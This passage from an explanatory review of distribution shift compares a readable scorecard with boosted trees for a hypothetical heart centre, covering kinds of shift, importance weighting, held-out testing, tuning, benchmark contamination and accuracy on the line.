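The two assumptions therefore give opposite rankings from the same records and charts. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* has a similar example in which a single classifier's estimated error depends on which of the two assumptions the analyst makes.

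The centre's overall death rate may help it choose between the two assumptions, and most hospitals know this rate even if nobody has linked deaths to charts. Covariate shift implies that about 15% of the centre's patients die, and label shift implies 40%. A rate near 15% would rule out label shift here, but it would not prove covariate shift, because the risks of stable and unstable patients could both have changed in ways that leave the overall rate the same.

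With more than two kinds of chart, the centre can also test for label shift using charts alone. Under label shift, its mix of charts would be a weighted average of the mix among Boston's deaths and the mix among Boston's survivors. Many mixes are not, and observing one of them would be evidence against label shift. Charts alone can't test for covariate shift, which is compatible with any mix.

Importance weighting becomes unreliable when a type of patient common in the target is rare in the source. If only 10 of Boston's 1,000 patients had been unstable, each would have a weight of 30. With the trees right about 4 of them and the scorecard about 6, the estimate would still be −6 points, but a single different outcome would move it by 6 points. If Boston had no unstable patients at all, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. An analyst who overlooked this would estimate a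 target difference of zero, since the models agree on every stable patient. The true difference could be anywhere from −30 to +30 points, even if the covariate shift assumption held.

Reweighting can also do harm when the source has plenty of data but the covariate shift assumption is false. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give two examples where each input is again a number from 0 to 1. In the source, the outcome is 0 for inputs between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 for all others. The target contains only inputs above 0.9. The available rules predict 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it. Ordinary training picks a cutoff of 0.7, which makes the fewest errors on the source, so it predicts 0 for every target case. Training on reweighted data ignores everything below 0.9 and predicts 1 for every target case. If covariate shift holds, the reweighted rule is always right on the target and the ordinary rule is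 always wrong. If the target outcomes are all 0 instead, the results are reversed. The source data and target inputs are the same in both examples, so they can't be used to tell which one applies.

When P(y | x) can change in any way, the disagreement rate limits the accuracy gap between the models, but the inputs provide no other evidence about which is better. A centre that expects some concept shift can narrow the range of possible differences by assuming a limit on that shift. In the blood-pressure example, importance weighting implies that the trees are right on 40% of disagreements. If the centre's doctors are confident that the true share is within 10 percentage points of this, the target difference is between −12 and 0 points, and the scorecard is at least as accurate. If they are only confident that it is within 20 percentage points, the range is −18 to +6, and either model could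 be more accurate.

### Which shifts occur in practice

Evidence from tabular data suggests that concept shift often harms predictions more than covariate shift, although much research on robust prediction assumes covariate shift. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces WhyShift, a benchmark built from five datasets. Three come from the US census and cover income, moving house and public health insurance, and the others cover taxi journeys and road accidents. The team trained more than 86,000 configurations of 22 algorithms and tested them mostly on data from other states or cities.

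To find out why accuracy fell, the team looked at the kinds of cases that are common in both places. If a model does worse on those cases in the target, the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, which is called concept shift. A change in the mix of cases accounts for the rest of the fall. Concept shift accounted for more than half of the fall in 87% of the 169 source-target pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. The paper's introduction gives this share as 80%, which is still a large majority.

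These pairs are not a random sample of shifts, since the team counted only those with a large loss of accuracy. None of the data are clinical. The result may also depend on whether the model is applied in a new place or at a later time. When a model of public insurance in New York was trained on data from 2010 and tested on data from 2017, concept shift accounted for only 13% of the 6-point fall in accuracy.

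Whether a shift counts as concept shift also depends on which variables the data include. An income model trained in California lost about 10 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, mostly from concept shift. Liu and colleagues suspected language was the cause, because speaking English well may affect pay differently where most people speak Spanish. When they added English proficiency to the inputs, the loss shrank to about 2 points. Adding it made no significant difference for a model trained in California and tested in South Dakota. A hospital might likewise turn part of a concept shift into a covariate shift by recording the right variable, such as whether another hospital had already treated the patient, but it would have to know which variable was missing.

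*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, the same team's later expansion of the study, covers five datasets and 60,000 configurations. Concept shift was again the most common kind of shift, and algorithms designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones.

Evidence from other datasets suggests that these shifts usually occur together. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) found label, covariate and concept shift in all eight datasets they measured from Gardner and colleagues' TableShift benchmark, including hospital readmission, diabetes and hypertension. Their explanation is that an unrecorded factor often affects both the inputs and the outcome. A state's economic policy, for example, can change both household incomes and who receives food stamps, so moving a predictor to another state brings several kinds of shift at once.

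Their figures cannot show which shift is largest. The study measures concept shift by how much information the place gives about the outcome once the inputs are known. This cannot exceed 1 bit for a binary outcome. Gardner and colleagues describe all their tasks as binary, yet seven of the eight values are close to 2 bits. The study is better evidence that the shifts occur together than of their relative sizes.

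Once outcomes from the target are available, an analyst can work out which kind of shift changed a ranking. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a change in average performance into the part due to new inputs and the part due to a new relation between inputs and outcomes. The same split works for the difference in performance between two models. In the blood-pressure example, the scorecard led by 3 points in Boston, and importance weighting predicted that it would lead by 6 at the centre. If the trees actually lead by 4 points there, the new mix of patients moved the difference by 3 points towards the scorecard, and the changed relation moved it by 10 points towards the trees.

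That accounting depends on how well the weights are estimated. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes a procedure for credit models that tests first for a change in the mix of borrowers and then for covariate shift. It attributes any remaining drop in performance to deterioration of the model itself, consistent with concept shift. Errors in the earlier steps end up in that remainder, so a poor estimate of the weights can be mistaken for concept shift.

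### Models that tie on the source data

Even a correct assumption about how the data will change may not be enough to tell whether interpretable models as a group do better than opaque ones, because models of the same type can differ. Rudin's Rashomon set, the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one, may contain many tree ensembles and many scorecards. Machine-learning researchers call a problem underspecified when the source data cannot be used to distinguish between models that would behave differently elsewhere. Training still returns one model, and which one may depend on a minor setting or on the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices.

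Imagine that the sickest patients in Boston nearly always go to one ward. A model can then predict death from the patient's blood results or from the ward, and do about equally well in Boston. At the heart centre the ward code means something else. Suppose a developer trains the trees twice and the scorecard twice, and all four models are 90% accurate in Boston:

| | Accuracy at the heart centre |
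|---|---|
| Trees, run 1 (relies on blood results) | 85% |
| Trees, run 2 (relies on the ward) | 75% |
| Scorecard, run 1 | 81% |
| Scorecard, run 2 | 77% |

The trees average 80% and the scorecards 79%, a difference of 1 point, but the two runs of the trees differ by 10 points. A study that compared one model of each type could find anything from an 8-point lead for the trees to a 6-point lead for the scorecard.

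A model may rely on the ward even when blood results are enough for the prediction. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) trained a linear classifier to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using features that were enough to separate them perfectly. They then added a feature, comparable to a background colour, that matched the correct answer in some share of the training cases and in none of the test cases. The stronger this spurious correlation was in training, the less accurate the classifier was on the test.

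They trace the failure to two causes. The first is geometric. With the extra feature, the classifier can separate most training cases using smaller weights on the digit features, which then have to separate only a minority of cases alone. The second is that gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, picks up the correlation early and can take a very long time to unlearn it. Their theory covers linear classifiers, so a model's simple form does not by itself protect it from spurious correlations.

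It is less clear how much repeated training runs differ on real tabular data. In WhyShift, models with similar source accuracy often had very different target accuracy. For accident models moved from California to Oregon, source accuracy explained only about 4% of the variation in target accuracy. But that comparison mixes 22 algorithms with 200 settings each, so it does not isolate the effect of retraining one model. Reddy and colleagues, citing TableShift's own results, report that changing the random seed has no statistically significant effect on that benchmark's datasets. So the 10-point gap between runs in the example is possible in principle but may be unusual for data like these. Differences in settings are probably a bigger concern, because in the expanded WhyShift study the choice of underlying model and its settings mattered more than the details of the robust training method.

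The heart centre will use one particular trained model, so it needs the target difference between the exact two models on offer. If a vendor later retrains the trees, the centre should treat the new version as a different model and compare it with the scorecard again, even if the vendor reports the same accuracy in Boston.

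## Testing both models on labelled data from other places and times

The heart centre would not need these assumptions if it had outcomes for its own patients. Until it does, the nearest substitute is labelled data from other hospitals, or from later years, that was not used to build either model. Testing both models on this data measures the target difference for those places and times. The centre still has to assume that it resembles them, but it no longer has to specify which kind of shift separates it from Boston.

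### How to run the test

If the scorecard and the trees are finished products, an analyst only has to run both on each outside hospital's patients and subtract one accuracy from the other, hospital by hospital. A developer who still has to build the models has more decisions to make, and several of them can tilt the result. With records from six hospitals, a fair procedure would be:

1. Hold out one whole hospital, and keep its patients out of training, tuning and data preparation.
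2. Write down the tuning rule before looking at any result from that hospital. One rule would be to try 50 settings of each model and keep the most accurate on spare patients from the other five hospitals.
3. Give both models the same number of trials and the same prepared variables.
4. Train each chosen model several times with different random seeds.
5. Subtract the scorecard's accuracy from the trees' on the held-out patients, and average over the seeds.
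6. Repeat for each hospital and report all six differences.

Patients from one hospital share its equipment, codes and habits, so when patients are split at random, a model can learn these from the training patients and use them on the test patients. *Beyond IID* (2026), a comparison of 11 types of model on 142 tabular datasets, measured the effect on two datasets with natural groups. Splitting the rows at random instead of by group changed which model ranked higher in roughly a quarter of model pairs on one dataset and a fifth on the other.

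The rule about prepared variables follows from Rudin's claim that simple models predict about as well as complex ones once an analyst has prepared the data well. If the analyst spends a month preparing the scorecard's variables but gives the trees the raw records, any difference in their results may come from the preparation rather than the type of model.

### What different splits can show

| Split | Example | What it can show | Main limit |
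|---|---|---|---|
| By place | Train on five hospitals, test on the sixth | Whether the difference holds at a new hospital | Few hospitals share their records |
| By time | Train on patients up to 2022, test on 2023 | Whether the difference lasts as patients and treatment change | No evidence about other hospitals |
| Synthetic corruption | Delete a tenth of the blood results | The effect of one known fault, at a chosen strength | Real changes may be of another kind |
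| Artificially cut region | Train on patients under 70, test on older ones | How each model extrapolates beyond its data | No real hospital may differ in this way |

Time splits are often feasible, because a single hospital can make one from its own records, but researchers rarely use them. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025) examined 100 academic benchmark datasets and judged that 53 might contain changes over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to test for them. They then assembled eight industrial datasets, on tasks such as predicting loan defaults and delivery times, and compared time splits with random splits of the same size. On random splits, the boosted-tree program XGBoost did 2.02% better on average than a plain neural network, more than double its 0.91% advantage on time splits.

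Synthetic corruptions let an analyst change one thing at a time, which no natural split allows, but they are a weak guide to natural shifts. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) cites earlier work in which robustness to synthetic shifts did not guarantee robustness to natural ones. Artificial cuts of the data have a similar weakness, though they suit questions about extrapolation. One of the few direct comparisons of additive models with black boxes uses them.

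### Tuning without the target's answers

The rule about tuning comes from image recognition, where researchers learned that tuning can decide which method wins. By 2020 they had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, which means training on several sources to do well on an unseen one. Some papers did not say how they had chosen their settings, so readers could not rule out that the test data had guided the choice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) used their test suite, DomainBed, to rerun eight of these methods on seven image datasets alongside plain training, which minimises the average error.

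They chose settings by three rules. One used spare data pooled from all the training domains, another left out each training domain in turn, and the last used spare data from the target domain. The choice of rule had the largest effect on a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, where the relation between colour and answer varies from domain to domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method meant for such cases, looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every training domain.

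| Data used for tuning | Plain training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Training domains left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Target domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM beats plain training by 11.7 points when both are tuned on target data. When both are tuned only on source data, IRM trails slightly if the training domains are pooled for tuning and leads by about 2 points if each is left out in turn. A researcher who tuned IRM on target data but plain training on pooled source data would report a lead of 18 points. Averaged over all seven datasets, none of the eight methods beat plain training by more than a point under any of the three tuning rules.

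Later results are similar. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found that no specialised training objective significantly beat plain training when tuning used only source data. But some papers, including *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025), still tune on target data, so readers of a published comparison should first check which data the tuning used.

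*Moment Alignment* (2025) defends the practice by arguing that few practitioners would deploy a model without trying it on at least a little target data. That reasonably describes a heart centre with some labelled patients. The centre can then use the result to judge how good each model is after adjustment to its patients. This is useful if the centre will make that adjustment, but much less so if it plans to install the model unchanged.

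The centre must also score the models on patients it did not use for tuning. Suppose every version of both models is right on 80% of the centre's patients, and the centre tries 100 settings of the trees and 5 of the scorecard on the same 1,000 patients. If the versions' errors were independent, the best trees would score about 83.2% and the best scorecard about 81.5%, purely by luck. Versions of one model share many errors, so the false lead would be smaller, but it would still tend to favour the model with more settings.

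There is only weak evidence that tuning by leaving out whole source hospitals, which imitates the real problem, works better than tuning on pooled data. In DomainBed, plain training averaged 63.8% accuracy with the first method and 67.0% with the second, although most of the difference came from the coloured digits. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) used two image benchmarks to develop a rule that shortlists settings by pooled accuracy, then prefers those whose accuracy is high and similar across the left-out domains. He then tested it unchanged on 14 target domains from two other benchmarks. It improved accuracy over pooled tuning by 0.1 points on average, with an interval from −0.7 to +1.0, and did worse on nine of the 14 targets.

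For tabular data, *Beyond IID* found that tuning on grouped or time-based splits gave somewhat better models than tuning on random splits but barely changed their ranking. A developer comparing a scorecard with trees can therefore justify tuning on either kind of split, provided they use the same kind for both models and choose it before seeing the results.

Zaveri's experiment also shows why one training run is not enough. He trained each chosen setting with five seeds, and the better tuning rule depended on the seed for 11 of the 14 targets. More seeds make each hospital's result steadier, but with only five hospitals, the average difference can still be uncertain by nearly 4 points, as calculated earlier.

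### What the tabular benchmarks have tested

Gardner and colleagues designed TableShift to test models this way on tabular data. It has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, finance, education, public policy and voting, each of which holds out part of a real dataset. For example, the food-stamp task tests models on a different region of the United States, and the hospital-readmission task tests them on patients admitted from a different source.

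The team compared 19 methods, including three kinds of boosted trees, a plain neural network, several neural networks built for tables, and a range of training methods meant to resist shifts. Each method had 100 tuning trials, scored on source data only. No method consistently beat the boosted trees on the target data. All 19 methods were opaque, with no linear model, additive model or short tree among them. The published results therefore lack the kind of comparison the heart centre needs, between a readable and an opaque model on target data, although anyone can add a readable model and run it on the same data.

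Two features of the benchmark's design limit what a hospital can conclude from the results. The team included only tasks on which well-tuned boosted trees had a statistically significant shift gap, so the benchmark can't show how often a shift does no harm. The task closest to the heart centre's, predicting death in intensive care, splits patients by type of insurance, so a good result there is weak evidence of how a model would perform at a new hospital.

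The benchmark's clearest finding about the size of the loss is that accuracy changed more where the outcome's frequency changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. This correlation depends heavily on a few tasks. The tuned boosted trees lost 11 to 34 points on the four tasks where the outcome's frequency changed most, and no more than about 6 on any other task.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose the trees correctly flag 40% of the patients who die and clear 95% of survivors, while the scorecard flags 60% and clears 92%. Under label shift these percentages stay the same everywhere, but accuracy does not:

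| Death rate | Trees' accuracy | Scorecard's accuracy | Target difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.5% | 88.8% | +0.7 points |
| 20% | 84.0% | 85.6% | −1.6 points |

Both models lose accuracy and their order reverses, though neither has become worse at telling the two groups of patients apart. A report of differences by hospital should therefore also give each hospital's outcome frequency. We cannot tell from the correlation which kind of shift occurred, because a new mix of patients and a changed relation between charts and outcomes can both alter the death rate. The correlation is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that concept shift caused most of the loss in performance in their data.

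Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on a very large number of tables, often artificial ones. A hospital would give such a model the Boston records and its own patients' charts, and the model would predict the missing outcomes without further training. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) ran nine of these models on three TableShift tasks, with default settings and five seeds. They report that the AUROC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060. One task was to predict repayment of home-equity loans, on which tuned boosted trees had lost 23 points of accuracy in TableShift. The models and measures differ, but the contrast is what one would expect if much of that loss came from a change in how often people repaid.

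The models' ranking changed on the loan task, where two versions of a model called TabICL had middling scores on source data but the best scores on target data. However, the source test set had only 278 borrowers, and all nine models scored between 0.70 and 0.74 on it. A single score in that range has a margin of error of at least 0.06 either way, so the original ranking may have been mostly chance. The paper also says that every model did worse on target data in every task, but its own comparison of training strategies includes some that did slightly better. The team tested no boosted trees or readable models, so its results cannot help with the heart centre's choice.

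*Beyond IID* tests a wider range of models, including linear and logistic regression, mainly to find out whether foundation models can replace boosted trees and conventional neural networks. A foundation model matched or beat every other type of model on about 70% of the datasets. But foundation models did worse on grouped data, where the test cases come from groups absent from training, and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. Several of the paper's authors also develop some of the models it ranks, including foundation models, so the unfavourable result on grouped data is more credible than the favourable overall result.

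Rubachev and colleagues provide the most useful numbers on a simple baseline. On their time splits, a linear model did worse than XGBoost on all eight datasets, though the gap varied a great deal. For predicting whether a shopper would redeem an offer, the AUROCs were 0.567 for the linear model and 0.576 for XGBoost, while for loan default they were 0.817 and 0.867. A linear model also isn't necessarily readable. These datasets have between 103 and 986 features, and nobody could take in 986 coefficients the way a doctor takes in a 15-variable scorecard. The team left the linear model out when it compared time splits with random ones, so we can't tell whether the passage of time widened or narrowed XGBoost's lead.

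Rankings do change under shift, then, but most of the documented changes are among opaque models with similar scores.

### When the test data are already in the training data

Holding out a hospital works only if its records are new to both models. This is easy to guarantee for a scorecard or a set of trees trained on the Boston records, but harder for a pretrained model, whose developers may have collected millions of tables from the internet.

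In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) investigated Tabula-8B, a language model trained on about 4 million such tables. Its developers had acknowledged that up to a third of their test tables might also occur in the training data, but expected little effect. Gorla and Puduppully searched the training data for rows from the datasets on which the model scored highest. They found some of those test sets in full. In other cases they found the same records under different column names, or the fact needed for the answer, such as the weekday of a given date. Removing duplicate rows would not have caught these last two kinds of overlap.

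They also compared the model with a rule that always predicts the most common outcome. The model did no better than this rule on 65 of 165 datasets. Because they searched only for the datasets with the best scores, their study doesn't show how common the overlap is across the benchmark.

Other checks have found smaller overlaps. *FlexTab* (2026) reports that 8 of its 158 test tables also appeared in its pretraining data. The search was for exactly matching rows, so the true number may be higher. *TabSTAR* (2025) points out that an earlier model, CM2, was trained on more than 2,000 public datasets, so none of them is suitable for testing it. When the training data are secret, outsiders can still check for overlap by querying the model. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) describes a statistical test that prompts a language model to complete or recognise rows from a public dataset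 and compares its success with simple guessing methods.

In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much prior exposure helps the image model CLIP. They trained it to forget what it had learned about a collection of drawings, paintings and photographs, while continuing to train it on other images. Its accuracy on the collection's clip art was 53%, compared with 67% for a version that was only trained further on the other images. Accuracy on ordinary photographs from another collection also fell, from 52% to 49%, so the procedure damaged some general ability and the 14-point difference probably overstates the benefit of exposure.

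Contamination can bias a comparison with a scorecard only in the pretrained model's favour. The heart centre could avoid it by testing on hospital records that were never public, or on patients admitted after the developers had finished collecting data. Pretraining only on artificial tables also removes most of the risk.

### When benchmarks rank methods differently

Even clean tests may disagree about which method is best. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) looked at published results for methods meant to stop neural networks from relying on spurious correlations. The best method on one popular image benchmark, Waterbirds, was the second worst on another, NICO++. Averaging the two scores would hide this disagreement without showing which method to use.

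The team proposed three conditions for a valid benchmark of this kind. First, a model trained in the standard way should do much worse on some groups of cases than on others, since otherwise there is no problem to solve. Second, different methods should get different scores. Third, the benchmark should rank methods much as other benchmarks do when spurious correlations make their tasks similarly hard. ImageNetBG, one of the benchmarks they examined, failed all three.

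They then tested choosing a method for a new dataset by finding the most similar valid benchmark and taking the method that did best on it. This gave the best or joint-best result on five of eight datasets, usually by about a point or less. On one of the other three, it did almost 8 points worse than choosing the method with the best average over all valid benchmarks.

Later work has not produced a dependable shortcut. *OOD-Chameleon* (2024) trains a model to pick a training algorithm from the features of the dataset, because different algorithms do best under different shifts. Zaveri tried something simpler in 2026. For each of his four image benchmarks, he picked the tuning rule that had done best on the other three. On average this was 0.4 points worse than ordinary pooled tuning, with losses of 1.9 and 0.3 points on two benchmarks and gains of 0.2 points on each of the other two.

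These results concern ways of training neural networks, which often differ by a point or two. A large difference between a scorecard and a set of trees might be more stable. XGBoost's lead over the linear model, for example, was stable across eight quite different industrial tasks. A small difference could easily reverse from one benchmark to the next.

Bell and colleagues' measure of similarity is also of limited use to the heart centre. To calculate it, an analyst needs outcomes from the new dataset and labels for the groups in which the spurious correlation holds or fails. A centre with both could compare the scorecard and the trees directly on its own patients. Without outcomes, it has to judge similarity from what it knows, such as the kinds of patients each hospital admits, how it treats them and how many die. It should decide which hospitals resemble it most before it finds out which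 model did better there.

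## Predicting the shifted ranking from ordinary test accuracy

Even if the heart centre can't find labelled data from a similar hospital, it has both models' test scores from Boston. Researchers have often found that models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If the pattern held for every pair of models and every shift, the centre could choose the model that scored higher in Boston.

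### How tightly models follow the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to recognise images, and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on source data. On many shifts, the models fell close to a single straight line, even though they differed in design, settings, amount of training data and training time.

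The fit was closest after the team converted accuracies to the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that share of a normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, and 84% has a probit of about 1. The scale stretches differences near 100%, where moving from 98% to 99% removes half of the errors. The line is then

probit(OOD accuracy) = a × probit(ID accuracy) + b

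A line with a = 0.98 and b = −0.46 gives the predictions used in the earlier example of effective robustness:

| | Boosted trees | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Boston accuracy | 92% | 87% |
| Probit | 1.405 | 1.126 |
| Probit × 0.98 − 0.46 | 0.917 | 0.643 |
| Predicted accuracy at the heart centre | 82% | 74% |

The trees' predicted lead grows from 5 points to 8, because the same distance in probits covers more percentage points nearer 50%. Any line that slopes upwards preserves the models' order, so the centre needs a and b only to predict the size of the lead. Fitting a and b requires other models' accuracies on the target data, although *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to use unlabelled data instead.

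Miller and colleagues measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy (in probits) that the line accounts for:

| Shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photos in ten categories, to a new collection made the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, a larger photo collection, to a new collection made the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images to later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
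| Wildlife photos to new camera sites, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos to new camera sites, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Even when R² is high, source accuracy can rank similar models in the wrong order, because R² partly reflects how widely the models' accuracies vary. Suppose that nearly all models score between 44% and 97% on the target, that R² is 0.98, and that the models' deviations from the line are normal and independent. A model that leads by 92% to 87% on the source then loses on the target only about 0.3% of the time, but one that leads by 92% to 91% loses about 26% of the time. If R² were 0.54, as for the wildlife models trained from scratch, even the model with the 5-point lead would lose about 28% of the time.

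Miller and colleagues also offer a simple theory of why a line might appear. Suppose patients who die and patients who survive form two equally common bell-shaped clouds, and a linear classifier draws a boundary halfway between them. The probit of its accuracy is the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, divided by the cloud's spread. If that distance is α times as large in the target data and the spread is γ times as large, every such classifier's probit changes by the same factor, α/γ. The clouds may also move in a random direction, but with very many variables this movement is almost parallel to any given boundary and barely affects accuracy.

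The theory is less reassuring for a short scorecard. The team's simulation used 100,000 variables. With its shift settings and a spread of 1, the theorem limits the effect of the random movement to about 0.004 on the probit scale, with 95% probability. With 15 variables the limit is 0.35, more than the 0.27 gap between the trees' and the scorecard's predicted probits. The theory also assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. If the target changes the features that some models rely on, those models can perform far worse than the rest.

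### Whether readable and opaque models share a line

On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues found that some simpler methods followed the same line as neural networks. These were logistic regression, nearest-neighbour classifiers (which copy the answers of the most similar training cases) and kernel machines (which also work by similarity). Only logistic regression has a simple form, and even that is unreadable here. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a model with one weight per number for each of the ten categories has 30,720 weights. The result is evidence that linear models need not follow a separate line, but the experiment included no model that a person could read.

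For tabular data, Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between ID and OOD accuracy across TableShift's 15 tasks and 19 methods. They conclude that improving a model's ID accuracy will probably improve its OOD accuracy too. But the figure pools all the tasks, and some tasks are easier than others on both source and target data. This alone can produce a strong correlation, as in a made-up example with three tasks:

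| Task | Trees, ID | Scorecard, ID | Trees, OOD | Scorecard, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 92% | 90% | 88% | 90% |
| Medium | 82% | 80% | 78% | 80% |
| Hard | 72% | 70% | 68% | 70% |

The correlation across these six pairs of scores is 0.97, but the model with the better in-distribution score scores lower on every target. The heart centre has one task, so it needs to know how well the line predicts the ranking of models within a task.

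Gardner and colleagues also found that ID accuracy and the change in the outcome's frequency together account for about 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy. The change in frequency helps to predict how far accuracy will fall on a given task, but it is the same for every model tested on that task, so it can't help to rank them. The unexplained 1% can also be enough to reverse a close ranking. If OOD accuracies had a standard deviation of 12 points, the typical prediction error would be 1.2 points.

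None of the 19 methods was interpretable, so TableShift can't show whether scorecards and trees fall on the same line. It does show that tabular methods can fall on separate lines. When results were averaged over the tasks where all the methods could run, the ordinary methods formed one line, and the methods designed for robustness formed a parallel line at lower ID accuracies. A robust method could therefore have lower ID accuracy than an ordinary one but the same accuracy on the target data.

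Scorecards and trees might differ in the same way. Each family could have its own tight line, with the two lines at different heights. The best scorecard in Boston would then also be the best scorecard at the heart centre. In the worked example, the scorecard would overtake the trees if its family's line were more than 0.27 higher on the probit scale, which would raise its predicted accuracy from 74% to above 82%. A close fit within each family does not show how far apart the two lines are. Researchers have to test both families on the same targets to measure that distance.

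A single line may also fail to fit both pretrained models and models trained from scratch. In the wildlife test, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch, and a setting that limits the size of a network's weights also affected the line. On the satellite images, pretrained models followed the same line as the others. A hospital comparing a scorecard with a tabular foundation model shouldn't assume either pattern will apply.

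### Shifts that break or reverse the line

The linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy did not hold in the test that most resembles the heart centre's problem. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in images of breast-cancer tissue, then tested them on images from a new hospital, where staff stained and scanned the tissue differently. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The range was still wide after the team averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Training on deliberately altered images reduced the variation but did not remove it, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation.

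A shift can also hurt some models more than others by adding noise to particular features. R² was only 0.44 when the team added equal random noise to every part of the CIFAR-10 images, but 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images. This fits an extension of their theory in which equal noise does the most damage to features that varied little in the source data, and so to the models that relied on them.

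Errors in the training labels can make the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to classify satellite images in which the region was linked to the correct answer, and gave each training label a 50% chance of corruption. They tested more than 400 models. Among those that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, models with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker with noisy labels when early stopping, smaller networks or similar limits kept the models from fitting all of them. The correlation was also negative in a version of the experiment with coloured digits at high levels of label noise.

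The explanation involves nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the outcome. Suppose a hospital has wrongly recorded a healthy patient as dead. The patient's real risk factors predict survival, so a model can fit the wrong label only by using a nuisance feature, such as the last digit of an admission number. Each such adjustment has little effect on predictions for source data, but the effects of many adjustments can add up when the nuisance features change.

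Suppose a linear model predicts death when its score is above zero, and gives a patient who will die a score of +2. If it also puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 40 nuisance features, and each is on average one unit lower at a new hospital, the score falls by 4 on average and the model wrongly predicts survival. With only 10 such features, the score would fall by 1 on average and the prediction would usually stay correct. Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of this result for shifts in the opposite direction to the model's weights. In their simulations with noisy labels, more training data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, because the larger dataset contained more wrong labels to memorise.

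This mechanism should favour a short scorecard, which has too few parameters to memorise many errors. But it may matter little in the heart centre's case, because hospitals record deaths reliably and developers usually limit boosted trees before they fit every training case. The risk is greater when the outcome is a diagnosis code that staff often enter wrongly and nobody has limited the opaque model's fit. Both image experiments used far more label noise than most hospital records are likely to contain. Networks trained on clean labels still showed a positive linear relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy, despite the spurious correlations in their data.

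A large enough concept shift can break the linear relation between source and target accuracy even when the labels are perfect. In WhyShift, source accuracy sometimes explained almost none of the variation in target accuracy. But the evidence from tabular data is mixed, as Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the amount of concept shift in a TableShift task and the loss of accuracy.

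### Benchmarks where shortcuts keep working

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most benchmarks with a clear line are not evidence that spurious correlations rarely do much harm. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop abstract, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition. The non-causal link to the outcome must reverse in the target, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

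A simplified hospital example shows why the line has to vanish. Suppose predictions from blood results are right for 80% of patients everywhere, while predictions from the ward code are right for 90% in Boston. Several models follow the ward code for some patients, chosen at random, and the blood results for the others:

| Share of patients for whom the model follows the ward code | Boston | Target where the ward code is right 85% of the time | Target where it is right 60% of the time |
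|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 85% | 82.5% | 70% |
| All | 90% | 85% | 60% |

At the 85% target, the ward code is less useful but still beats the blood results, so the models stay in the same order and lie on an upward line. At the 60% target, the order reverses. All the models tie at 80%, where following the ward code is no better than using the blood results, so models that rely on the ward code do worse than the others only when the target is below 80%.

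Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets for testing generalisation and found that most still showed accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher ordinary test accuracy also tended to score higher on the shifted test. They call such datasets misspecified for measuring robustness to spurious correlations, because a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the shifted test. They recommend building tests around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the link between a shortcut and the outcome.

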